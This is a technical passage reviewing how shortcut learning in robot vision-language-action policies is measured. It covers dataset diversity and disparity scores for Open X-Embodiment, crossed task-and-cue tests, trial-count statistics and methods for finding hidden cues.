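Two invented pools show how the scores behave. Each has two sub-datasets of two images. In the robot-like pool, the images within a sub-dataset are almost the same and differ moderately from those in the other sub-dataset. In the web-like pool, the images within a sub-dataset differ widely, but each image has a close match in the other sub-dataset. The calculation leaves out comparisons of an image with itself.

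| | Robot-like pool | Web-like pool |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within each sub-dataset | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Squared distances between sub-datasets | 0.30 for all four pairs | 0.10 for two pairs, 0.80 for two |
| Diversity at $t=1$ | 1.02 | 2.01 |
| Disparity at $t=1$ | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Diversity at $t=20$ | 1.49 | 1,200,000 |
| Disparity at $t=20$ | 403 | 14.8 |

The robot-like pool has the lower disparity at $t=1$ but much the higher disparity at $t=20$. Xing and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared OXE with vision and multimodal datasets. Most robot recordings show indoor tabletops, which limits how different two images can be and keeps disparity low at low temperatures. But each laboratory has its own set-up, so images from different sub-datasets are rarely very close, and at high temperatures only close images lower the score. Disparity at a single temperature could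 therefore support either conclusion, so it is better to plot disparity over a range of temperatures.

Xing and colleagues also divide disparity by diversity to measure fragmentation. In the example, this ratio is higher for the robot-like pool at both temperatures. But they define diversity only for individual sub-datasets and don't explain how they combined the 27 values, so another team's ratio may not be comparable with theirs.

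At high temperatures, diversity is roughly the number of distinct scenes. If a sub-dataset has ten equally common scenes, each nearly constant and far from the others, then one pair of episodes in ten is similar and the score is about 10, whether there are 1,000 episodes or 100,000. If one of the scenes accounts for 90% of the episodes, the score is only about 1.2.

If the calculation includes each image's similarity to itself, a sub-dataset of only 50 episodes cannot score above 50, however varied it is. Xing and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these self-comparisons.

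The overall disparity can also hide how isolated most sub-datasets are. Suppose that 27 sub-datasets all lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from one another, which gives a disparity of about 22,000 at $t=20$. If two of them overlapped enough to have an average similarity of 0.5, the disparity would drop to about 680, although the other 25 would be as isolated as before. A table of similarities for every pair of sub-datasets shows which ones are isolated.

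### What the scores show for Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues compared OXE with ten vision and multimodal datasets, including ImageNet-1K, COCO and LAION-400M. At $t=20$, the OXE sub-datasets had much lower visual and textual diversity than those datasets. Even DROID, a more recent robot dataset designed for diversity, was lower by several orders of magnitude.

That gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because the score grows exponentially with squared distance. If all pairs of images in a dataset were equally far apart, increasing the squared distance by 0.35 would multiply the score by about 1,000 at $t=20$. Still, DROID scores below collections of photographs because it shows the same scenes far more often than photographs from the web usually do. According to *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent generalist policy, DROID has 92,000 episodes from 564 scenes,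 or about 163 per scene.

The comparison does not establish how much diversity is enough. A robot that works on tabletops doesn't need the variety of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that was one of the ten datasets compared. Xing and colleagues varied viewpoints and object positions directly in their controlled experiments, so their results don't show how much shortcut learning to expect at a given diversity score.

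On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the image features, the OXE sub-datasets formed separate clusters with minimal overlap, whereas the vision and multimodal datasets often intermingled. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the width of the gaps between clusters has no meaning, but the high disparity at high temperatures also supports the finding of minimal overlap.

The sub-datasets also have few instructions in common. Only 13 of the 351 pairs (3.7%) share a task. Most of the 27 sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, counted as distinct instructions, so a handful must supply nearly all of the pool's 182,158 tasks.

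Counting instructions by their wording may understate the overlap, because "put the cup on the plate" and "place the cup on the plate" would count as two tasks. The text features lie closer together across OXE sub-datasets than across the comparison datasets, which is consistent with this. Anyone repeating the count should first group instructions that mean the same thing.

The pool is also unbalanced across robots. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025), which presents an augmented version of the pool, reports that four robot types supply over 85% of OXE's real trajectories: Franka, xArm, Kuka iiwa and Google Robot. Many others appear in only one or two datasets. Most of the datasets also show a single robot in a fixed environment, so the arm in an image can identify the source dataset, as the background can. Disparity does not reflect the imbalance among robots because it weights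 every pair of sub-datasets equally, regardless of size.

### Clusters inside a single sub-dataset

A sub-dataset may consist of several isolated parts. Of the three OXE examples above, Language Table has harmless clusters that differ only in lighting, while the clusters in Berkeley AutoLab UR5 and CMU Stretch correspond to different tasks. Xing and colleagues don't count how many of the 27 sub-datasets have the same problem.

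The diversity score can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful ones. Suppose a sub-dataset has four equally common tasks, and half its episodes are brightly lit and half dimly lit. If every task occurs equally often in both conditions, knowing the lighting doesn't help predict the task, and all 2 bits of uncertainty about the task remain. If two tasks occur only in bright light and the other two only in dim light, knowing the lighting leaves 1 bit. The images could be equally far apart in both cases, which would give the same diversity score.

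Once the first images are sorted into clusters, one can tell these cases apart with little extra work by counting how often each task occurs in each cluster. Similar proportions across clusters suggest that the clusters are harmless. For a dataset like Berkeley AutoLab UR5, it also helps to plot cluster and task against recording time. If a laboratory records one task in the morning and another in the afternoon, each task becomes associated with how the room looked at that time.

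### Predicting the source or the task with a classifier

Computer vision researchers have long used a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier must identify which dataset an image came from. *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a study of head scans, recounts the original result by Torralba and Efros, whose classifier was right 39% of the time with 12 datasets, compared with 8% for guessing. Another team reached 66% with four sets of brain scans, where guessing would give 25%.

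*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) revived the test and found that such a classifier can learn features that generalise and transfer. Memorising the training images would not explain this. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to driving, licence plates, brain scans and text. No one appears to have published a result for the sub-datasets of a robot pool, though the test would be easy to run because the source of each episode is known.

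For a robot pool, the test would estimate how much the scene reveals about which sub-dataset an image came from. In the mixture model, this limits how much the scene can reveal about the task. Low accuracy from a strong classifier would therefore be reassuring. High accuracy is a warning, but the differences it detects are harmless if every sub-dataset has the same tasks in the same proportions. The image also contains the objects the robot has to handle, so a test of the background or viewpoint should mask them.

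A more direct approach is to train a classifier to predict the task from the first image. Its average log loss on new episodes, in bits, is an upper estimate of $H(\ell \mid o)$, which is the most that ignoring the instruction can raise a policy's training loss. The test set should contain only whole episodes held out from training, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical.

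Results from Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, suggest that distances between features are a poor substitute for such a classifier. They grouped episodes from LIBERO-Object by their CLIP image features, without using the task labels. The groups matched the tasks with 20% accuracy when only the first frame of each episode was used, and with 86.8% accuracy when the first, middle and last frames were used.

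The scene in LIBERO-Object must identify the task early on, because the policy that *LangForce* trained without instructions hardly ever failed on that suite. Xiao and colleagues also report a cross-validation accuracy of 82.8% for the first frame alone, which suggests that the features contained the information and the grouping failed to find it. They list the same three-frame results under LIBERO-Spatial, so one of the labels may be wrong. If the results belong to LIBERO-Spatial, the conclusion would still hold, since the policy without instructions also did well on that suite.

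*ReSteer* (2026) trained a classifier of this kind on a policy's internal visual features, and the classifier identified the task with 95.8% accuracy. The images came from the policy's own attempts at the tasks, in which the arm's movements can reveal the task, so this figure doesn't measure how well the starting scene alone identifies it.

A classifier can show that a dataset contains a correlation, but not that a policy will use it. The diversity and disparity scores have the same limitation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the correlations that policies trained on OXE exploit.

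### Measures that cover the whole episode

Scores based on the first frame also miss how the robot moves, where it grasps an object and what happens afterwards. Object positions affect the image features, but so do the background and camera, and the score does not separate their effects. Xing and colleagues say they could not precisely measure the diversity of target positions or grasps, because collecting and labelling such data on a large scale is too difficult.

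Xiao and colleagues include more of the episode by joining the CLIP features of the first, middle and last frames into a vector $x$. For a dataset of $n$ episodes, their diversity entropy is

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_\sigma(x_i,x_j)\Big),$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a similarity that falls with distance, much like the exponential in the diversity score. If an episode's similarity to itself is 1, the entropy cannot exceed $\ln n$. It reaches this limit when no episode resembles any other. Most of the 21 datasets they examined come very close to it, as these four illustrate. The last column is $e^{\hat H}/n$, roughly the share of episodes that are not redundant.

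| Dataset | Episodes | Reported entropy | Highest possible | Non-redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Buds | 50 | 3.912 | 3.912 | 100% |
| NYU Door Opening | 435 | 5.269 | 6.075 | 45% |
| Bridge | 28,935 | 9.912 | 10.273 | 70% |
| Fractal (the RT-1 data) | 87,212 | 11.372 | 11.376 | Over 99% |

Xiao and colleagues interpret Fractal's high entropy as a sign of rich coverage and Austin Buds' low entropy as a sign of limited variability. But Fractal is also the largest of the datasets and Austin Buds the smallest, and with the narrow similarity they chose, entropy mostly reflects the number of episodes. It is more informative about NYU Door Opening, where they rightly point to redundancy.

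They also propose a score for learnability, which is how much a model improves from training on a dataset. Across LIBERO tasks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual improvement of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. Within the Spatial and Object suites, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.33, so much of the overall agreement comes from differences between suites. Improvement here means higher success on the training tasks, which a shortcut can also produce.

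Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, measure how varied demonstrations are from the complete sequence of images, robot states and actions in each one. They treat each demonstration as a path and compare paths with a signature kernel, which measures similarity in shape and order but ignores the speed at which the robot follows the path. The entropy of the resulting table of similarities is higher when the demonstrations are more varied.

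In RoboMimic, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, this entropy correlated with policy success, with coefficients between 0.74 and 1.00. But the comparison included subsets with different numbers of demonstrations, and larger subsets tend to have higher entropy, so part of the correlation may reflect the amount of data. Each of these comparisons also covered only one task. A dataset could have highly varied movements and still show each task in only one scene.

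### Newer pools

Xing and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other large robot datasets, because these also combine separate collections. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published the paper's two scores for any pooled dataset released since.

*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) makes the closest comparison. It used OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, as a reference and averaged each query image's similarity to its closest match. Its own dataset of human videos, even when limited to 10,000 episodes, scored higher than OXE, DROID, AgiBot World beta and EgoDex, a set of hand recordings from laboratories. This score measures how much of the visual world a dataset covers, so a pool could score well and still be completely fragmented, with each laboratory covering a different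 part.

Other descriptions of recent data also do not show whether factors such as robot, task and object vary independently. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) assesses its dataset's diversity along five axes, including those three, but variety along each axis does not guarantee independence. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, found several well-separated spatial clusters in trajectories from AgiBot-World-2026 and took them as a sign that the data cover distinct regions of the workspace. These clusters could also lead to shortcuts if each region has its own tasks.

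Developers still pool separate collections, as they did recently for RLDX-1. Besides OXE and DROID, *RLDX-1 Technical Report* lists Galaxea Open-World, with 150 task categories in 50 scenes, and AgiBot World, with 217 tasks in 106 scenes. These totals don't show which tasks occur in which scenes. Galaxea could have three task categories in each scene, with none shared between scenes, or all 150 in every scene. A table of the number of episodes for each combination of task and scene would show the actual distribution.

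## Testing whether a trained policy relies on a shortcut

To find out whether a trained policy exploits a correlation in its training data, an experimenter has to pair tasks with scenes they don't usually appear in and watch which task the robot attempts.

### The crossed-combination test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose two tasks and a cue that might identify them, such as the camera viewpoint.
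2. Train or fine-tune the policy on matched pairs only, so that task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B.
3. Test the policy on the matched pairs, to check that it has learned both tasks.
4. Swap the cues, so that the robot has to do task A in the presence of cue B, and task B in the presence of cue A.
5. Record whether the robot completes the instructed task in each trial and, if it doesn't, which task it attempts.

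Xing and colleagues built their version from LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten simulated tasks in which the arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names the place. The cue is the camera viewpoint, which varies between −10 and 90 degrees. One sub-dataset combines up to five bowl positions with one range of viewpoints, and the other uses different positions and a different range. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task. Xing and colleagues rendered each from four random viewpoints, which gave 200 demonstrations per task but only 50 distinct movements.

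In a crossed trial, the bowl is in a position from one sub-dataset and the camera is within the viewpoint range of the other. A policy that relies on the viewpoint reaches for a place where the bowl stood in the demonstrations filmed from that range.

LIBERO-Spatial scenes normally contain two bowls, but Xing and colleagues removed one, partly to include a policy that takes no instructions. With only one bowl, a policy can succeed in a crossed trial by finding the bowl, so success is not evidence that the policy uses the instruction.

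Testing whether a policy follows the instruction requires both possible targets to be in view. In one test on a real robot, a tissue bag and a snack bag were on the table in every demonstration. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed 20 of putting the snack bag there. In a setup of this kind, a fine-tuned π0 had an out-of-distribution success rate of 0.2 and a shortcut degree of 0.6 after the cameras were swapped.

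Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a separate group, repeated the simulated test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a VLA on one set of tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right. On crossed trials, the VLA never completed the instructed task, and its shortcut degree was 0.73.

These results show that policies can learn such shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are. Xing and colleagues deliberately chose viewpoint ranges around the point where each policy changed from robust behaviour to relying on the viewpoint. They also used different settings for different models, so scores can't be compared across models.

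Because the experimenter builds the training data, the test shows whether a policy of this type learns the shortcut from such data, but not whether the policy relied on the viewpoint before the fine-tuning. To test an existing policy, the experimenter has to skip the second step, find pairings that already occur in the policy's training data, and cross those. The trial in which three policies went for a coke can instead of a spoon was a test of this kind, but it swapped the entire scene, so it could not show whether the background, the viewpoint or something else was responsible.

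### Scoring which task the robot attempted

Xing and colleagues had evaluators watch a video of every trial and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly the robot followed the cue. A trial gets 0.5 if, for example, the robot heads for a point midway between the two targets or hesitates noticeably. Xing and colleagues don't report how often the evaluators agreed or whether they knew which model they were watching. Both matter because the middle score depends on judgement.

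The average score also doesn't show how many trials received each score. In the real-robot result above, the success rate was 0.2 and the shortcut degree was 0.6. If every successful trial scored 0, the robot might have clearly followed the cue in 60% of trials and attempted the correct task but failed in another 20%. It might also have clearly followed the cue in only 40% and behaved ambiguously in another 40%. Publishing the number of trials with each score would remove this ambiguity.

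Gerigk and colleagues instead judged each trial by which bowl's location was nearer to the gripper when it first closed, a rule that a computer can apply to any number of trials. They ran 40 trials for each of the four combinations of task and viewpoint and repeated this for three training runs, which gave 240 crossed trials per model.

A weakness of this rule is that it assigns every trial to the closer location, even when the gripper closes far from both. A policy that closed the gripper at random points would be nearer the wrong location about half the time, so the rule would record a shortcut rate of around 50% even though the policy wasn't using the shortcut. It would help to set a maximum distance and record a trial as unclear if the gripper closes farther than that from both locations.

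Assigning each task to a different arm largely avoids the problem, because the policy's choice of arm shows which task it is attempting. Gerigk and colleagues did this in another simulator, RoboTwin, and on a real two-armed robot. The left arm placed an object on the left, and the right arm placed it on the right.

### Separating shortcuts from competence failures

A policy can fail a trial because it relies on a shortcut or because it can't do the task, so the invented results below include counts of which task each of three policies attempted, as well as its successes. Each policy had 20 crossed trials, ten with task A and ten with task B.

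| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the instructed task | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Attempts the instructed task but fails | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Attempts the task that the cue suggests | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OOD success | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Shortcut rate | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Shortcut degree | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Policies 1 and 2 have the same out-of-distribution success rate, but only Policy 1 relies on a shortcut. It nearly always attempts the task associated with the cue. Policy 2 nearly always attempts the correct task but can't complete it under the new conditions, which is a competence failure.

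Policy 3 seems to follow the cue half the time, but it could get this result even if the cue had no effect on it. If it attempted task A in every trial, it would be right whenever the instruction was for task A. When the instruction was for task B, the cue would be the one that goes with task A, so every attempt would count as a shortcut. Reporting the two crossed conditions separately would reveal this, as would testing on matched pairs, where the policy would also attempt task A every time. A policy that picked a task at random would have a similar shortcut rate and would also often choose the wrong task on matched pairs.

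Training a second policy as a control makes the comparison more convincing. The control should have the same design and number of demonstrations as the original policy, but its training data should show each task with each cue. If the control succeeds in the crossed conditions and the original fails, the likely cause is the way the original data paired tasks with cues. If both fail, the task may be too difficult under those conditions.

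### How much 10 or 20 trials can show

Real-robot tests often use only 10 or 20 trials per condition. The table, calculated for this reference with the exact binomial method, gives 95% confidence intervals for a rate estimated from that many trials.

| Observed rate | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–31% | 0–17% |
| 10% | 0–45% | 1–32% |
| 20% | 3–56% | 6–44% |
| 50% | 19–81% | 27–73% |
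| 80% | 44–97% | 56–94% |

Twenty trials are enough to distinguish Policy 1 from Policy 2, because their intervals (56–94% and 0–25%) are far apart. Even 10 trials can reveal a severe shortcut, but they can't establish that a policy has none, because a policy that takes no shortcut in 10 trials could still take one almost a third of the time.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) counted how often a policy packed an item that the instruction did not name in grocery packing tests on a real robot. A policy trained on the paper's own exploratory data did so in 3 of 20 trials before a further round of training and in none afterwards. If the extra training had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 23% of the time.

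These calculations treat the trials as independent. If the experimenter reuses the same few object positions, 20 trials contain less information than the intervals suggest.

More trials can't make up for testing only one training run. When Gerigk and colleagues trained a variant of SmolVLA three times on the same data, its average shortcut rate was 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Two runs with no shortcuts and one with a rate of about 50% would give almost the same figures. Someone who tested only one run could have concluded either that the model was safe or that it had a serious problem.

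### Testing whether the instruction matters

Another approach is to remove the instruction. *LangForce* removed it during training and found that this made little difference on RoboCasa, which it attributes to the close similarity between the training and test scenes. But a policy trained with instructions might still have learned to use them, so one also has to test policies trained that way.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three such VLAs that had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. They first removed the instruction at test time. They then used LIBERO-CF, a benchmark they built by pairing LIBERO's existing scenes with new instructions, which they call counterfactual. Each new task is feasible, but the fine-tuning data contained few or no demonstrations of it in that scene. The table gives average success rates over the suites of each benchmark.

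| Model | LIBERO, with instruction | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF, completes the new task | LIBERO-CF, completes the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The clearest evidence of a shortcut is in the column for the old task. The models often completed the task they had learned in that scene, even though they had been instructed to do something else. A policy that was merely confused by the new words would be unlikely to do this so often.

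A drop in success after removing the instruction does not prove that a policy follows instructions. π0's success fell to 18.5% without an instruction, yet it still completed the old task in 45% of trials when given a counterfactual instruction. The drop may have occurred because π0 had never seen an empty instruction in training and behaved erratically when it got one.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also gave OpenVLA-OFT empty instructions and found almost no effect on the Object suite. They report a significant drop only on the Long suite, and suggest that long tasks require more guidance from language. But Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% on Long and only 10.0% on Goal for the same kind of model. The result from Fang and colleagues agrees with *LangForce* and is easier to explain, because Goal is the suite in which the scene does not identify the task.

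LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that involve objects which were previously only part of the background.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks in which the robot has to handle a different object.
- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

A policy can fail the new tasks because it relies on a shortcut or because it lacks the necessary skills. Lack of skill is a particular concern in CF-OOD, where the policy may never have learned to pick up the object. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction. On average, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of trials and the old task's object in 83.6%. π0.5 touched them in 30.8% and 65.6% of trials, respectively.

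Contact is a looser criterion than where the gripper first closes. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the old object in 37.1%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so it touched both in some trials, perhaps brushing against one on the way to the other. In CF-Object, it touched the named object in 6.0% of trials and the old object in 59.4%. It therefore touched neither in at least a third of trials, and the old task can't explain those failures.

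Fang and colleagues also plotted π0.5's grasp positions over 50 trials on tasks from CF-Spatial to see where the policy was reaching. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the original object. With a counterfactual instruction, they were spread between that object and the newly named one. With no instruction, most were still around the original object.

They then removed the old task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. This is good evidence that the old object had been attracting the models, although a less crowded table might also make the tasks easier. Removing an unrelated object as a control would show how much of the improvement came from the less crowded table.

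Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests show why it matters where a robot goes when it fails. They placed three identical white cups on a table and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup, but only one each with the left and right cups. The robot then reached the correct cup in 2 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 3 of 10 when told to take the right one. Both results are compatible with choosing at random, which would succeed a third of the time, so only a count of how often the robot went to the middle cup could show that it had a habit of going there. They do break down the failures in another test, with a cube that was absent from the fine-tuning data. The robot failed 5 of 10 trials, and in 4 of those 5 it fell back on what it had learned in the scene.

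Researchers can test a policy with changed instructions on an existing benchmark. Fei and colleagues changed the target to another object in the same LIBERO scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and in the trials they examined, the robots still tended to go for the original object.

### Why a drop under perturbation does not prove a shortcut

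Perturbation benchmarks change one aspect of the test conditions at a time and measure how much the success rate falls. LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues introduced, is a common choice for VLAs. It varies the camera viewpoint, lighting, background textures, object layout, image noise, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. According to *See What Matters* (2026), it has 10,030 test tasks.

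| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 61.0% |

Drops of this size show that a policy is fragile, but not why. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, so the policy has to map images to movements differently. Even a policy that interpreted the instruction correctly could reach for the wrong point in space. The new viewpoint also wasn't used for another task in training, so there is no particular wrong task for the policy to switch to. An ordinary success score wouldn't distinguish such a switch from any other failure.

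*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) supports the geometric explanation. It expressed a VLA's movements in a local frame that depends on the observation, instead of in fixed world coordinates. On LIBERO-Plus, this helped most when the camera or the robot's starting position changed, where geometry matters most. If encoding movements differently prevents some of the failures, those failures may not have come from choosing the wrong task.

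A small drop doesn't prove that a policy has no shortcut, either. Rewording an instruction leaves the task unchanged, so a policy that ignores language will pass. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, yet it almost never completed the new tasks in LIBERO-CF. Similarly, changing the table's texture doesn't move the objects, so a policy that identifies the task from their arrangement can still do well on the background test.

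Robustness to lighting may reflect which cameras a model has rather than which cues it learned. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera for three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist, the models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero. The wrist camera films the object from close up, where changes in lighting have less effect.

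Fei and colleagues' results for object layout come closer to a test for shortcuts. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, including π0, but moving the target greatly reduced their performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where objects stood in training. This is plausible, but performance could also drop if a policy recognised the object in its new position and couldn't grasp it there. To distinguish these cases, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows whether the arm went to the old position.

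Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus, but their scores vary with the type of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a model that was robust to changes in language, lighting, background and layout after training on standard LIBERO data alone. Since the same narrow dataset can produce both fragile and robust policies, a drop in success rate doesn't measure how strong the correlation in the data is.

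Perturbation benchmarks are still useful for choosing what to test next. If success falls sharply when the background changes, the background is a reasonable cue to try in a crossed test.

### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All of these tests require someone to guess which cue to vary, and finding no reliance on one cue is little evidence about others. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA on a real robot to place a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, then swapped the colours. The policy took no shortcuts in 40 crossed trials. When they also put a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, a newly trained SmolVLA took the shortcut in 11 of 40 trials.

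The relevant cues are still unknown for policies trained on OXE. Xing and colleagues call for methods to find them automatically, and several 2026 papers offer parts of such a method.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, look for the parts of an image that affect a policy's actions. They hide random sets of image regions by blurring them, and measure how much the predicted action changes each time. Let $a^*$ be the action predicted from the full image and $\hat a_k$ the action predicted under mask $k$. Let $m_{k,j}$ be 1 if region $j$ is visible under that mask and 0 if it is hidden. If each region stays visible with probability $p$, the importance of region $j$ over $N$ masks is

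$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,j})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a^*\rVert^2.$$

This is roughly the average change in the action when region $j$ is hidden. Each mask also hides other regions, so even a region with no influence gets a score above zero. The regions' ranking is therefore more informative than their individual scores.

They then calculate what share of the highest-scoring regions shows something irrelevant to the task, such as a wall, a reflection or an unused object, and call this the nuisance mass ratio. If 12 of the 30 highest-scoring regions are on the wall and the other 18 are relevant, the ratio is 0.4. They report that the ratio predicts how well policies generalise.

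The masks can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but somebody must still label the irrelevant regions to compute the ratio. The ratio could also miss a viewpoint shortcut completely, because a policy can infer the camera angle from how the robot arm and the table look, and both count as relevant. Hiding a region might also change the action without changing the task, for example by moving the gripper slightly off course while it still heads for the same object.

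*VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target object, the robot or the background during complete trials and records whether the policy succeeds. It fills the masked area in several ways because each removes different visual information. This shows whether a region matters to the outcome, but an image with a large part missing is unfamiliar to the policy. The policy could therefore fail because it can't handle such images, rather than because it relies on the masked region.

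*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) alters whole inputs instead of image regions. It divides a successful run into phases, changes the camera images, the instruction or the robot's own position readings during some phases, and lets the policy continue from the resulting state. This could reveal, for instance, that the instruction has no effect even in the opening phase, when the robot chooses its task, but not which image feature the policy used instead.

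Another strategy is to trace failures back to the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested this on a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background, and vertical pulls against another colour. The robot then had to do the task against a white background.

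The paper's method, Cupid, estimates which demonstrations contributed to the failures, and it identified those that combined horizontal pulling with a white background. Another method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish failed from successful trials. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but did not cause the failures. Cupid needs no list of suspected cues, but a person still has to work out what the demonstrations it identifies have in common. The researchers had also planted this cue themselves, and a cue would be harder to recognise among the million episodes of OXE.

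Nobody appears to have used these methods to list the cues that a policy trained on OXE relies on. Any cues they identified would be candidates that a crossed test would have to confirm. If the candidates were the background, the viewpoint and the type of robot, with two values each, crossing them would give eight combinations, or 160 trials per instruction at 20 trials per combination. Each factor would then have 80 trials at each value, enough to detect a fairly large effect and to see whether a cue matters only in combination with another.

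## How much depends on the data and how much on the model

An experimenter can look for the cause of a shortcut by varying either the training data or the model while holding the other fixed. Xing and colleagues mainly varied the data, and could make the same policy take the shortcut or drop it. Gerigk and colleagues varied the model, and found that VLAs trained on identical demonstrations ranged from never taking the shortcut to always taking it.

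### Changing the data and keeping the model

In Xing and colleagues' simulated LIBERO test, the bowl stood in one set of places when the camera filmed from one range of angles, and in other places when it filmed from a second range. They changed four things about this data:

- the width of each range of viewpoints
- the distance between the centres of the two ranges
- the number of bowl positions in each sub-dataset, from one to five
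- the layout of those positions, which were either separated, so that each sub-dataset had its own area, or intertwined

They tested three policies. Diffusion Policy takes only images as input and processes them with a small image network. MiniVLA is a VLA with fewer than one billion parameters. They trained both from scratch. The third, π0, had already been trained on large robot datasets, and they fine-tuned it to see whether this pretraining would protect it from shortcut learning.

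When the sub-datasets had little variety or were far apart, all three policies (MiniVLA, π0 and Diffusion Policy) relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in crossed trials. Widening the viewpoint ranges or moving them closer together weakened the shortcut in all three. Intertwining the bowl positions also helped. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset helped MiniVLA and π0, but not Diffusion Policy.

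At intermediate settings, a policy no longer took the shortcut of heading for the wrong place, but it still couldn't put the bowl on the plate. Someone who improved a dataset step by step and recorded only the success rate would see zero several times in a row and might abandon a change that was working.

Some of the improvement may have come from an easier test. Suppose the two ranges are centred on 20 and 60 degrees, and the experimenter tests the first set of positions from 60 degrees. Widening each range from 5 to 15 degrees either side of its centre reduces the distance between the test view and the nearest training view of those positions from 35 degrees to 25. Moving the centres closer together also reduces this distance. Widening each range only on the side away from the other would add variety without reducing it.

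The experiment on bowl positions also changed the amount of data. There were 200 demonstrations per task, so going from one position to five in each sub-dataset raised the total from 400 to 2,000. More demonstrations of the same pairings wouldn't have contradicted the shortcut, so variety is the more likely reason for the improvement. Repeating the comparison with the total held at 400 would separate the two effects.

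Xing and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy didn't benefit because it receives no instructions and so has more difficulty identifying what matters in the image. Each instruction in this suite names the bowl's location, such as the top drawer, so the other two models have a second source of information about where to reach. But Diffusion Policy also differs from them in its image network, image resolution and way of producing actions. Training MiniVLA without the instructions would show whether language is responsible.

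The effect of the layout is hard to explain with mutual information. Each position belongs to only one sub-dataset in both the separated and intertwined layouts, so the mutual information between viewpoint and position is the same. The distance between positions must therefore matter as well. In the intertwined layout, a crossed trial often puts the bowl between positions that appear in the training data from that viewpoint, so the policy can interpolate. In the separated layout, the policy has to extrapolate to an area where the training data never shows the bowl from that viewpoint.

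### When more viewpoints made things worse

Xing and colleagues then increased the number of viewpoints from two, shared by ten tasks, to ten, one for each task. This removed the independence within each sub-dataset. With the same test positions and viewpoints as before, MiniVLA's OOD success fell to zero, and they report that the change introduced shortcuts.

The table compares idealised versions of these two datasets with two other ways of using ten viewpoints. All the figures are this report's own calculations, assuming that the tasks are equally common and fall into two groups of five.

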